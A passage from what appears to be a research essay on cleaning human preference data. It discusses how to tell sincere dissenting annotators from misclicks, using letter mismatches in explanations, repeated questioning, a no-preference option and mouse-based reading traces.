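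The explanations make some misclicks easy to detect. Annotators often refer to answers by letter, as in "I preferred Response D". If the letter doesn't match the recorded choice, the person probably clicked the wrong button. This check works only for explained choices, so the researcher should apply it equally to majority and dissenting choices and report results with and without the mismatched ones.

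Asking people again is more reliable. Suppose 700 of 1,000 annotators prefer the popular answer and 300 prefer another. Each annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time, choosing one of the other three answers at random. About 360 recorded choices will go against the popular answer, and about 90 of those will be mistakes. If the researcher asks everyone again and keeps only dissenters who give the same answer twice, about 246 remain, and only about three of those are mistakes.

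This method excludes some sincere dissenters who make a mistake on one of the two occasions, and it keeps people who misread the question the same way twice. But finding the same people again is feasible, since *PRISM-X* (2026) re-recruited participants from PRISM for new experiments.

The second round should include a "no preference" option, so that annotators without a preference aren't forced to choose and then counted as dissenting. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing individual annotators' preferences partly so that researchers can study ties.

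Records of how people read could help explain the remaining choices. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had annotators reveal it by moving the mouse. Three people judged each pair. In 54% of trials, annotators reread a section, most often the answer they went on to choose. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, while long reading times and frequent movement between sections were associated with lower agreement. Annotators also tended to skip the later parts of answers.

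A dissenter who never uncovered the paragraph that decided the matter for everyone else may have made an oversight, but one who read both answers in full and went back and forth between them probably wasn't careless. Reading traces still can't show whether a particular choice was careless, because slow reading may mean that the two answers are hard to separate, and someone who rejects an answer after its first sentence may have a firm objection to it. It would therefore be safer to use the traces to compare groups of choices than to delete the choices of anyone who read quickly. For example, the comparison could test whether reasons help more with dissents by people who read everything. Community Alignment contains no such traces, so this part of the test would require new annotators.
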